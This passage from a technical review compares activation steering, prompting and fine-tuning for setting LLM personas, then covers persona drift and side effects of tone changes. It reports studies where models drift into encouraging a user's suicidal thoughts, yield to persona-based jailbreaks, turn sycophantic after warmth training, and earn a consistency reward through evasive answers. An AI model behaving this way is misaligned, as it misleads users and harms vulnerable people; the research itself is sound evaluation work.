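While the model writes, a program adds the vector at that layer for every token:

h′ = h + αv

The scale factor α sets the direction and size of the shift. At 0 the model is unchanged, a positive value strengthens the trait, and a negative value weakens it. At 1 the shift equals the difference between the average activations of the two groups of replies. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 1) with the trait and (2, 2) without it. Then v is (2, −1), and an α of 1.5 turns an activation of (3, 3) into (6, 1.5).

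Steering strengths from different studies are not comparable. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* scales every vector to length one before applying it, so a strength of 5 in that paper is the same distance no matter how far apart the two groups of replies are.

### Fifty behaviours in one model

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025, revised January 2026), Bas and Novak applied the recipe to 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, adding each vector at layer 15. For comparison, they put "You are" and a description of the persona before the question. GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

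| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as flattery or deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for style and format varied. Steering could produce double spacing, but for capital letters it often did worse than the prompt.

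Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a disposition but can't supply knowledge. This is plausible because a steering vector averages a hundred replies in character, which preserves the manner they share but mostly removes details found in only one reply, such as a remark about radium or Paris. But they steered at only one layer, and they acknowledge that other behaviours may respond better at other layers.

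The advantage for personality traits is small, and the category covers only the Big Five. It is also somewhat unclear which model was prompted for the baseline, since the methods section names Llama 3.1 8B but an appendix caption names Llama 2 70B. If the caption is right, the comparison changes the model as well as the approach. The methods section also lists fine-tuning as a third approach, but the paper reports no results for it.

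### Strong traits in poor answers

Steering nearly halved the relevance of the replies, which averaged 44.0, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models, a Llama and a GPT. Coherence averaged 49.3, against about 88 with prompts. These averages cover all trials, so they may include steering strengths that no developer would choose.

A high trait score can hide this damage because the judge scored each quality separately. Suppose a customer asks why the light on a router is red, and the steered assistant answers, "Thank you so much for writing! I love hearing from people, and we'll get through this together." A judge scoring only agreeableness might give this reply a 95, although it doesn't explain the red light.

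As steering strength increases, the trait score rises, peaks at a low or moderate setting and then falls. Weak steering makes words that fit the trait more likely, but strong steering probably takes the activations outside the range that later layers learned to process, and the text becomes too repetitive or disconnected to show any trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) reports that a model switched between English and Chinese at extreme strengths. Relevance and coherence decline as strength increases, without first rising, so a developer who chooses the setting with the highest trait score will get answers that have already deteriorated.

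The vector itself is little help in choosing a steering strength. Across the 50 behaviours, the distance between the two groups of examples had almost no correlation with the trait score (−0.045). In the test that Bas and Novak plot, which used a vegan persona, a vector built from more examples could be applied at a higher strength.

### Attention heads that carry style

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, suspected that the usual place to add the vector causes much of the damage. The activation between layers carries everything the model has worked out so far, including facts and grammar, so a push there can disturb all of it. They looked for the components that produce the persona. Each layer has several attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens, and the layer adds their outputs together. The persona vector for that sum therefore splits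 into one part per head, c<sub>i</sub>, and each head's contribution is

s<sub>i</sub> = c<sub>i</sub> · Σ<sub>j</sub> c<sub>j</sub>

This product is large when a head's contribution is long and points in the same direction as the total. In both Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the same three heads in one layer stood out for all six personas tested, including humorous and evil.

They then compared places to steer by the highest average trait score each could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen, steering the three heads scored 60.7, while steering the activation after the whole layer scored 17.8. Steering the heads scored highest in 20 of 24 comparisons across the two models. The study only compares places to steer, so it doesn't show that steering heads works better than prompting. The coherence score also doesn't measure relevance, so the cheerful reply about the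 router would pass.

In Qwen, switching off the most important attention heads weakened a persona specified in the system prompt, while coherence and factual knowledge stayed about the same. Prompts and steering vectors therefore seem to act partly through the same components. In two larger models, these heads were spread over several layers, so they may be harder to isolate.

Izawa and colleagues also found that ordinary benchmarks can miss the damage. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed within 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at strengths where the written text had collapsed. This is probably because multiple-choice answers are too short for the collapse to appear.

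### When careful tuning favours steering

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* found that prompting worked better overall than activation steering. With a prompt that included examples, Llama 3.1 8B conveyed the right emotion in 87.3% of open-ended replies, compared with 74.6% when a vector was added at two middle layers. Steering strongly at every layer raised this to 92.4%, but fluency fell to 2.4 out of 5, compared with 4.6 for the prompt. Vectors gave smoother control of intensity. Adding words such as "slightly" and "intensely" to a prompt changed how strong the tone seemed, but replies conveyed the emotion about as often with either word.

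Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), two of whom co-wrote that paper, later reached the opposite result in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*. They argue that earlier studies tried too few strengths and measured them in arbitrary units. Their unit is half the distance between the averages of the two groups, so one unit moves an activation from the midpoint to the average of one group. They tried every layer, raising the strength until the text stopped being fluent. The models then answered questions about what they would do in everyday situations, and GPT-5.1 rated the Big Five traits in their answers from 1 to 5.

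The paper's summary score is 10 for perfect control and 6 for none. Subtracting 6 gives the average gap between answers steered towards a trait and answers steered away from it.

| Model | Prompt | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Steering vectors beat the prompt in 11 of 14 models, and combining them beat either alone in 13. The Gemma result shows that the outcome depends heavily on the model.

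The comparison favours steering in two ways. Blas and colleagues chose the best layer and strength for each trait using the same kind of test they later used to compare the methods, but they don't describe a similar search for better prompts. Their fluency check also mainly measures whether sentences are grammatical. In a sample essay about *Finding Nemo*, they changed the vector twice partway through, which no single prompt can do. The text flows well, but the father's name changes from Marlin to Martin and a "fish who is a diver" comes to the rescue. The paper therefore doesn't refute the loss of relevance that Bas and Novak found.

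Blas and colleagues also come closest to showing that equal increases in a trait setting can produce equal changes in the trait. They raised the strength from zero to its best value in nine equal steps and fitted a straight line to the trait scores. The line explained at least 85% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.85) in 89% of cases, and at least 95% in 48%. However, R² would still be 0.93 if the trait grew with the square of the strength, in which case the last step would add 17 times as much as the first. The scores apparently come from a classifier trained on the statements used to build the vectors, so nobody has shown that readers would perceive the steps as equal.

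Prompting also outperformed steering vectors in a broader comparison, *How Controllable Are Large Language Models* (2026). Prompts kept a combined score of about 3.0 however specific the requested behaviour was, while the best vector method averaged 2.43 on personality. Vectors matched or beat prompts only for the broadest requests. Bas and Novak similarly found that steering worked well for general traits and badly for particular people.

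The evidence is mixed on whether the prompt or the vector prevails when they conflict. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that explicit personality cues in the prompt consistently override the vectors. Yet Izawa and colleagues used vectors to suppress traits specified in the system prompt. The two studies built their vectors differently, and a prompt that overrides a weak or badly placed vector might not override a better one. Developers who combine the two methods can avoid this uncertainty by using both to target the same traits.

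### Which traits leave room for steering

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, audited 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with it. A trait was steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10 points, and intractable if its score barely moved or the model refused to produce examples of it.

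In Qwen, 28 traits were steerable, 24 were natural and one was intractable. In gpt-oss, 18 were steerable, 29 were natural and five were intractable. The model refused to write the examples needed for an "evil" vector. Empathy, patience and gentleness were natural in both models. Hyperbole was the most steerable trait in both, and impoliteness came second in Qwen.

The developer of a warm support assistant could therefore expect a warmth vector to add little, partly because the scores are already near the top of the scale. The audit tested only positive strengths, so it doesn't show whether a vector could make a naturally gentle model more curt. The trait scores may also be unreliable because gpt-oss scored its own replies.

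Trait schemes specify several traits at once, and adding steering vectors together is less reliable than filling in fields. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen with all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. Both traits came through in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both faded in 40. All 40 failures involved two individually steerable traits. Zeng and colleagues used the maximum strength for both vectors, so the combined push may have been too large. Testing the failed pairs at half strength would show whether the traits interfere with each other.

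Finding the best layer and strength is also slow. A full search took about ten hours per trait for Qwen on one GPU. Scoring 20 to 40 unsteered replies first correctly predicted the outcome for 92.5% of traits in Qwen and 88.5% in gpt-oss, so a developer can skip the search for traits the model already shows.

### Sounding generous and being generous

Sun and Zhang used economic games to compare a steered model's explanations with its choices. In the dictator game, Qwen 2.5 7B receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who cannot reject the split. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with an altruism vector at a strength of 3. Steering also increased the use of the word "kind" in its explanations from 0.02 to 1.1 times per reply.

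A judge's ratings of the replies didn't always change by the same amount as the model's decisions. In a game about paying someone back for a $100 loss, a steering strength of 5 tripled the altruism rating but raised the payment by only 50%.

In a trust game, the model decides how much money to send to a partner who has previously betrayed it. As the strength of a forgiveness vector increased, the judge rated the model's replies as more forgiving, but the model sent less. With steering, it talked about rebuilding confidence and offered a cautious $30 or so, whereas without steering it tended to express sympathy for the partner and focus on what both could gain.

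In the dictator game, a vector changed decisions, which persona prompts mostly failed to do in the tests by Han and colleagues. But the tasks and models were different, so the contrast is little evidence of how prompts and vectors compare. The trust game is a more useful warning for the support assistant. A vector meant to make it sound conciliatory could also make it offer smaller refunds, and a judge who scored only its tone would report an improvement.

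### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same traits

Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct comparison in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*. They prompted Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B with examples of all five traits, and separately fine-tuned a small adapter for each trait. They also steered Gemma's activations. The table shows how much each method raised the rate, from 0 to 1, at which a classifier recognized the requested trait.

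| Trait | Llama, prompt | Llama, fine-tuned | Gemma, prompt | Gemma, fine-tuned | Gemma, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Agreeableness | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| Neuroticism | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Openness | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.29 |

Handa and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning gives the strongest results. Its average lead is 0.10 for Llama and 0.05 for Gemma, but all of that lead comes from agreeableness. Without that trait, prompting is slightly ahead in both models. Openness barely rises with any method because the models already show it.

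They also conclude that fine-tuning reduces ability more, but their MMLU results don't support this. With either method, accuracy fell by an average of 7 percentage points in Gemma and 1 or 2 in Llama. Steering lowered Gemma's accuracy by 26 points, a much larger drop than Izawa and colleagues saw in other models.

The study doesn't show which method is better. The classifier and the fine-tuning data come from the same earlier project, which may favour fine-tuning. Each benchmark ran only once, and both models are small and old.

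*Psychological Steering in LLMs* also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to express emotions. The model conveyed the right emotion in 73.5% of replies after supervised fine-tuning and 57.8% after DPO, both lower than with the prompt that included examples. But each method used a different dataset, so the gap may reflect the data as much as the method.

Two other studies differ on how firmly a prompted persona holds. Maiya and colleagues found that their trained personas held up better than prompted or steered ones when the model was told to break character. In *Personascope* (June 2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Voldemort or Stalin. A two-sentence system prompt did at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning on every measure of identity, including whether the model still claimed to be Voldemort when asked to step out of character.

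Both results could be right. GPT-4.1 is presumably much better at following a system prompt than the models of 4 to 8 billion parameters that Maiya and colleagues used, and Maiya and colleagues' training was more elaborate. *Personascope* has only 8 to 32 samples per measure, and its result doesn't hold for every model. With the same kind of prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.35 for depth of adoption and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.96. Claiming to be Voldemort is also a different task from keeping a warm and brief tone.

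No study yet adequately compares prompting and fine-tuning for tone. An adequate study would use the same example replies in the prompt and in training, test several current models, and have raters score tone and relevance separately, without knowing which method produced each reply. Until then, the practical differences between the methods are a better basis for choosing than any ranking.

| | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Activation steering |
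|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Good for specific characters and rules, coarse for intensity | Good for the manner shown in the examples, but intensity is fixed unless training included levels | Fine control of intensity for broad traits, poor for particular people and some format rules |
| Side costs | Takes up space in every request; usually little loss of quality | Needs data and a training run; abilities can change and need retesting | Relevance and coherence fall as strength rises; each trait needs its own search for a layer and strength |
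| Access needed | Any chat model | The weights, or a provider's training service | The activations, which usually means a model with open weights |
| Reversibility | Immediate, by editing the text | Easy if the adapter is separate, otherwise the developer must restore the old weights | Immediate, by setting α to 0, even partway through a reply |

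## Whether a persona lasts through a long conversation

A developer writes a support assistant's system prompt once, but a customer may send the assistant forty messages. By the fortieth, the prompt is a small part of the text the model is continuing, and the replies may have grown long or lost their warmth. Researchers call this gradual loss of the specified persona "drift". The specification stays the same during drift, whereas agents that can edit their own persona file may change it.

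There are three main explanations for why a persona fades during a long conversation. The model may give the prompt less weight as the conversation gets longer. It may pick up the user's manner, since the user's messages are also part of the text it continues. Or it may revert to the default assistant manner it learned in training. All three could be true at once, and researchers have tested some more than others.

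### Drift within eight rounds

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." At each round, the researchers replaced the partner's message with a fixed test question, and a small program scored how well the answer obeyed the prompt. Across 200 conversations, the model followed its own prompt less as the rounds went on. It also began to follow its partner's prompt, which it had never seen.

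That is direct evidence of imitation, at least between models. *Echoing* (2025), by Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, reports the same failure in a study of more than 2,500 conversations between agents with different jobs. Agents abandoned their role and mirrored their partner in up to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the subject. A human customer may influence the model less than another model does.

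Li and colleagues also measured attention to the system prompt. When a model writes a token, each attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens. In the head they plotted, from the smaller Llama 2 7B, the system prompt's share of that weight stayed almost level within a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next.

To test whether this matters, they replaced π with π<sup>k</sup>, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 0.04 becomes 0.2. The model then followed its prompt better but did somewhat worse on general knowledge. In early rounds, this method did better than repeating the prompt, but in late rounds it did worse. A method that corrects fading attention should have its largest advantage in late rounds. The experiment shows that attention to the prompt matters, but it doesn't establish that the decline in attention causes the drift.

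### Back to the default manner

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of a second model by using fixed lists of user messages. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, for over 100 rounds. The user asked about the character's life and tastes in one set of conversations, and for help with ordinary tasks, such as planning a trip to Lyon, in the other.

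The models became worse at knowing the character, matching its speaking style and staying in character, especially in conversations with tasks. Every conversation fitted in the model's context window, so the prompt was still in context. On a Big Five questionnaire, the models' answers moved away from the character's profile and towards those of the same model without a persona.

A model returning to its default would produce this result, but so would a model that ignored its prompt, so the result can't distinguish the effect of training from fading attention to the prompt. Length doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because both sets of conversations had the same number of rounds. Questions about the character probably worked as reminders. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports an argument that a model with no human partner settles into whatever manner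 training reinforced most. This fits the results but remains a conjecture.

Newer models drift too. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Four judge models rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3 in each stretch of four messages, for a maximum of 54. The average fell from 27.5 in the first stretch to 7.6 in the last, after only 28 messages. Some of that drop may be natural, since a real student might also describe the worst of the day first and then chat about something else, and the study compared the models only with their own opening messages.

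### Away from the default manner

A model can also drift the other way, out of its default manner. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this drift in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They found a direction in the models' activations.

1. They built a vector for each of 275 roles, from editor to ghost, much as in *Persona Vectors*. The model answered 240 questions in each role, and a judge discarded the replies that didn't play it.
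2. They computed the direction along which these vectors differ most. It ran from bards and ghosts at one end to evaluators and consultants at the other, and the default assistant lay close to the consultants.
3. They then defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the default assistant's average activation minus the average of the role vectors.

Next, other models played users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns each on each of four subjects. The models under test had no system prompt. They stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when users worked through emotional problems or pressed the models about their nature.

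The latest user message predicted a reply's position on the axis well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but barely predicted the change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). Lu and colleagues infer that the position depends mostly on what the user has just said. If so, this drift is closer to a series of reactions to individual messages than to a gradual fading, and a customer who started asking about the router again might bring back the assistant persona.

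To limit the movement, they applied a cap to the activation h at several layers:

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length one, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5, the formula moves a position of 3 up to 5 and leaves a position of 7 unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, the cap cut harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four ability tests. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and τ using these same tests, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere.

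The evidence for long conversations consists of case studies. In one, Llama drifted until it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. The cap, which holds a model near its default persona, prevented this. It could suit a support assistant but would probably make a pirate persona harder to maintain.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep their default manner during real coding sessions in *ContextEcho*. They copied a session at several points and asked each copy questions such as "What's your favorite programming language?", then asked the same questions after meaningless filler of equal length. A judge gave 3 points for a fully assistant-like answer, such as disclaiming any preference, and 0 points for an answer that had drifted, such as firmly choosing Python. In one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real text than after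 the filler.

The shift was usually present at the earliest checkpoint and didn't grow after that. Replacing the earlier conversation with a summary, as coding tools do when space runs out, made almost no difference. The size of the shift is uncertain, because judges disagreed even about the direction of the average shift across all 57 sessions. It also varies greatly between models. In a later extension, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all. It is also debatable whether naming a favourite language is a fault, and many programmers would prefer a model that does so.

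### Reminders

Leins and colleagues tried three kinds of correction, each shown to the model for only one reply. The first was a short reminder to remember the persona in its system prompt. The second repeated the whole persona. The third was tailored: a second model was given the symptoms that had become too weak or too strong and wrote two to four sentences about them. The researchers applied the corrections either at three fixed points or whenever the score had moved by about 4.3 points.

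| Correction | First score | Last score | Cut in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Short reminder, fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, when drift appears | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona, fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona, when drift appears | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored, when drift appears | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Reminding the model of its persona only after it drifted had no clear benefit over reminding it on a fixed schedule. The short reminder had no significant effect on a persona with moderate symptoms, perhaps because subtle behaviour requires more guidance.

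I would discount the 87% somewhat. The second model worked from ratings of the same 18 symptoms that the judges later scored, so its corrections could target exactly what the test measured. Still, correcting only what has slipped is sensible. The last column also leaves out the first eight messages, before any correction could take effect. After that, with tailored corrections, the score fell by 0.32 points per checkpoint over five checkpoints, which accounts for 1.6 of the 7.7 points lost in total. Most of the loss had already happened, so a developer should start reminding the model early.

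The effect of a reminder also wears off. When the whole persona was reinserted on a fixed schedule, scores rose by an average of 0.8 points across intervals with an insertion and fell by an average of 5.2 across the others, which include the steep drop in the first interval. The obvious remedy is to keep the specification near the latest message at every turn, and the repeated mandate in *FinPersona-Bench* supports this. Doing so adds tokens to every request, but for the support assistant, one sentence about length and acknowledging the problem might be enough.

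Amplifying the original prompt's effect on the token scores may not work as well over a long conversation. Li and colleagues tested a method that does this, much as Jun and colleagues did with immoral fields. It worked very well in the first round, but the benefit did not carry over to long conversations.

Some reminders work because they contain the answer to the test question. Ding and colleagues restored nearly perfect scores in almost all their models with an exchange of about 78 tokens, but the exchange included the sentence "You don't have aesthetic preferences", and the test then asked about preferences. When they tested the exchange on other output formats, an unrelated exchange with the same structure helped just as much.

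### Training for consistency

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, found that simulated patients with depression could seem cured after a few turns, even though the researchers reminded the models of their role at every step. They therefore trained Llama 3.1 8B on whole conversations as a patient, a student or a chat partner. The measure they used as the reward was

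C = (1/T) Σ<sub>t</sub> J(P, r<sub>t</sub>)

where T is the number of replies and J is 1 if a judge model finds reply r<sub>t</sub> consistent with the persona P, and 0 otherwise. Training raised C by 58.5% for the chat partner, 37.6% for the patient and 20.6% for the student. It did better than fine-tuning on example replies, and C stayed high in longer conversations.

A model could earn this reward through the kind of evasion that *PICON* penalizes. Kim and colleagues tested the trained model alongside seven other groups of persona agents and 63 people. In each interview, the interviewer asked ten background questions, then 40 follow-ups based on the agent's answers, then the first ten again. They also asked the agents the background questions again in a new session. The table shows scores for some of the groups, on a scale from 0 to 1.

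| | Questions answered | Free of contradiction | Same answer at the end | Same answer in a new session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 | |
| Nemotron Personas | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Twin 2K 500 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Character.ai | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.59 |

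The model trained for consistency rarely contradicted itself, but it answered only a fifth of the questions, and many of its replies were irrelevant. This result is a serious objection to the reward, but it isn't a fair comparison of training with prompting. The prompted agents, Nemotron Personas and Twin 2K 500, ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger model, and Abdulhai and colleagues had trained their model for conversation rather than interrogation.

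The last two columns help separate drift from general instability. OpenCharacter, another fine-tuned model, gave the same answers 59% of the time in a new session but only 14% of the time at the end of a long one, so the long conversation seems to have caused much of the inconsistency. Abdulhai and colleagues' model was unstable in both cases. Twin 2K 500 was more consistent within a session than between sessions, probably because its earlier answers were still in its context. These scores don't measure tone.

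### Personas that start out alike

Personas can also be too similar to one another from the first reply. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, politics and hobbies. They compared the personas' answers to a 44-item Big Five questionnaire with those of 2,058 real people, and measured the share of people whose answers were close to those of at least one persona. This share ranged from 6% to 80% across the models. Even in the model that reached 80%, the personas' answers varied in far fewer independent ways than people's do, and adding more personas barely helped.

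Models that followed their assigned traits closely also exaggerated them. In Qwen3-32B, personas high and low in a trait were 13.7 standard deviations apart. Xiao and colleagues call a difference of 2 huge by human standards, but that benchmark comes from comparing groups such as men and women. Sorting people by the trait itself would put the top and bottom thirds about 4.1 standard deviations apart, assuming a normal distribution. The models still exaggerate by this measure, but less than the comparison with 2 suggests.

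Training for role-play made the convergence worse. Llama 3.1 8B reached 47% of the neighbourhoods, while a version trained on literary characters reached 16% and gave the neutral answer 84% of the time.

The models also wrote self-introductions as each persona, which come closer to showing tone. These mentioned gender in 89% of cases but social class in only 23%. Differences between personas accounted for 17% to 51% of the variation in linguistic features, depending on the model, and the rest was variation between repeated attempts at the same persona. This overlap between personas appears without a long conversation, so it is not drift. A drift test that compares each persona only with its own first messages would miss it, since two personas that sound the same from the start can both stay stable.

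### Prose or structure over many turns

None of these studies compares how fast prose and structured personas fade, and no other study seems to have done so. Shekkizhar and colleagues reduced mirroring to 9% by having agents respond in a structured format, but this changed the format of the replies rather than that of the persona. Jun and colleagues compared layouts in multi-turn scenes but did not report whether the gap between them widened as a scene went on.

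A direct test would put the same facts in both layouts, use a fixed list of user messages, and measure adherence at the first and fiftieth rounds:

D = (prose<sub>1</sub> − prose<sub>50</sub>) − (schema<sub>1</sub> − schema<sub>50</sub>)

A positive D means prose lost more. The test should include both users who write neutrally and users whose style is the opposite of the persona's, to separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of the model imitating the user.

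I expect layout alone to matter little here too. Observable targets could still help, because a program can check them without a judge model. If the support assistant's last three replies ran to ninety words, the program could insert a reminder about length and leave the rest of the persona unchanged. Nobody has yet tested whether such reminders slow drift in tone.

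## What else changes when the tone changes

A developer who asks for a warmer support assistant wants the same advice in kinder words. But the model may also become less accurate, more likely to agree with a customer who is wrong, or more likely to comply with requests it should refuse. Changes the developer did not ask for are called spillover. They can do more harm than a failure to sound warm, because a wrong reply can be harder for a customer to notice than a curt one.

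Luz de Araujo (2025), in *Specification overfitting in NLP systems*, describes a broader version of the problem, in which a system gets better at what someone specified but worse at serving the purpose behind it or at meeting some other requirement. For example, a model optimized to please users can stop challenging their false beliefs. Luz de Araujo proposes testing a system on requirements that were not used to prompt or train it.

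### How to measure spillover

The basic comparison is the same as for tone, except that the developer scores outcomes that should stay the same. For the support assistant, the questions might be these:

| Requested tone | Accuracy | Agreement with the user | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmer | Is the diagnosis still right? | Does it correct a customer who blames the wrong device? | Does it still decline a refund outside the policy? |
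| Briefer | Does it leave out a necessary step? | Does it drop the correction to save words? | Does it still explain why it declines? |
| More cautious | Does it avoid stating facts it knows? | Does it abandon a right answer when challenged? | Does it decline harmless requests? |

Agreement needs a more careful calculation, because a model that makes more errors in general will also make more when the user is wrong. The developer can ask each question twice, once plainly and once with a false belief added, such as "I think it's the cable." If E is the error rate, the extra agreement that the specification causes is

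A = [E<sub>spec</sub>(belief) − E<sub>spec</sub>(plain)] − [E<sub>base</sub>(belief) − E<sub>base</sub>(plain)]

Suppose the original assistant gets 10% of plain questions wrong and 15% of questions that include a false belief, while the warm assistant gets 16% and 30% wrong. The false belief adds 5 percentage points to the original assistant's error rate and 14 to the warm assistant's, so A is the difference, 9 points. On questions that include a false belief, the warm assistant's error rate is 15 points higher than the original's, and the remaining 6 points of that gap are a general loss of accuracy.

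These tests need more questions than a test of tone. If a new prompt flips 16% of answers between right and wrong, the per-question differences have a standard deviation of about 40 points. Detecting a 5-point change in accuracy then takes about 500 questions, by the earlier sample-size formula.

Accuracy can also change for reasons unrelated to the requested tone. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, gave nine open models personas with details that should not matter, namely twelve names and six favourite colours, and tested them on 27 tasks in knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Their measure of robustness is the worst result:

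robustness = min<sub>p</sub> [M(p) − M(none)]

where M(p) is accuracy with persona p and M(none) is accuracy without a persona. In the worst cases, accuracy fell by almost 30 points. Taking the minimum exaggerates small effects, since the worst of 18 random differences with a standard deviation of 2 points would be about −3.6 on average. That can't explain a fall of 30 points. A developer who sees accuracy drop after adding "be warm" should therefore check whether "your favourite colour is green" does the same.

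### Training models to be warm

The most thorough study of warmth is Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026). They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to be warmer while keeping its meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o.

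The original and warm models gave free-text answers to questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across tasks. After warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the same title (2026) uses the myth that coughing stops a heart attack as an example. Most models reject the myth, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response".

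The researchers also added sentences to the questions in which the user expressed a feeling, an attitude to the model or a false belief.

| Question | Extra errors by warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| As written | 7.4 |
| User expresses an emotion | 8.9 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User defers to or admires the model | 5.2 |
| User states a false belief | 11.0 |
| User states a false belief and expresses an emotion | 12.1 |

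The first figure is a regression estimate, and the simple average over the four tasks is 6.8. Subtracting that from the 12.1 in the last row leaves about 5 points for the belief and the emotion, so more than half of the gap is a general loss of accuracy. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average on plain questions is well below that range.

Several checks suggest that warmth itself is responsible. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but an effect of 7.0 points remained after adjusting for length. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics stayed about the same, except that Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points on one test. The models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. A developer who ran only the usual ability and safety tests would have missed the problem.

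In the most informative check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, described as direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Depending on the model and the kind of question, errors rose by as much as 3 points or fell by as much as 13, so fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't by itself reduce accuracy. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones throughout, and the difference was significant in 79% of conditions. The 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, had tested only two cold models and reported about 90%.

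The cold style is also more direct than the warm one, and directness alone may make a model more willing to contradict a user. The warm model may also have learned some of its errors from its training data, if GPT-4o softened corrections while rewriting replies in the warm style. The researchers checked 50 rewritten replies against the originals, so they could have missed a fault in a small share of the data.

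They also put the warmth instructions in a system prompt for three models without training them. Accuracy again tended to fall, but by less than with training and not in every case. When the user stated a false belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama 3.1 70B. Prompting for warmth seems less risky than training for it, though these models date from 2024 and newer ones may be better at changing tone without changing content.

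### Trait levels and benchmark scores

Trait schemes can have similar effects. Fitz and colleagues used adjectives like those of Serapio-García and colleagues to set one Big Five trait at a time to low, medium or high in five models. They then tested the models on knowledge, truthfulness and ethics. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

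| Model | No trait set | Low conscientiousness | High extraversion | Medium extraversion | High agreeableness | Medium agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83.2 | 44.4 | 78.6 | 86.4 | 83.8 | 86.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.1 | 72.9 | 73.7 | 81.1 | 80.4 | 83.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.2 | 65.0 | 70.4 | 80.0 | 78.0 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.5 | 43.3 | 62.1 | 77.7 | 71.0 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.6 | 50.6 | 46.5 | 59.2 | 50.3 | 58.3 |

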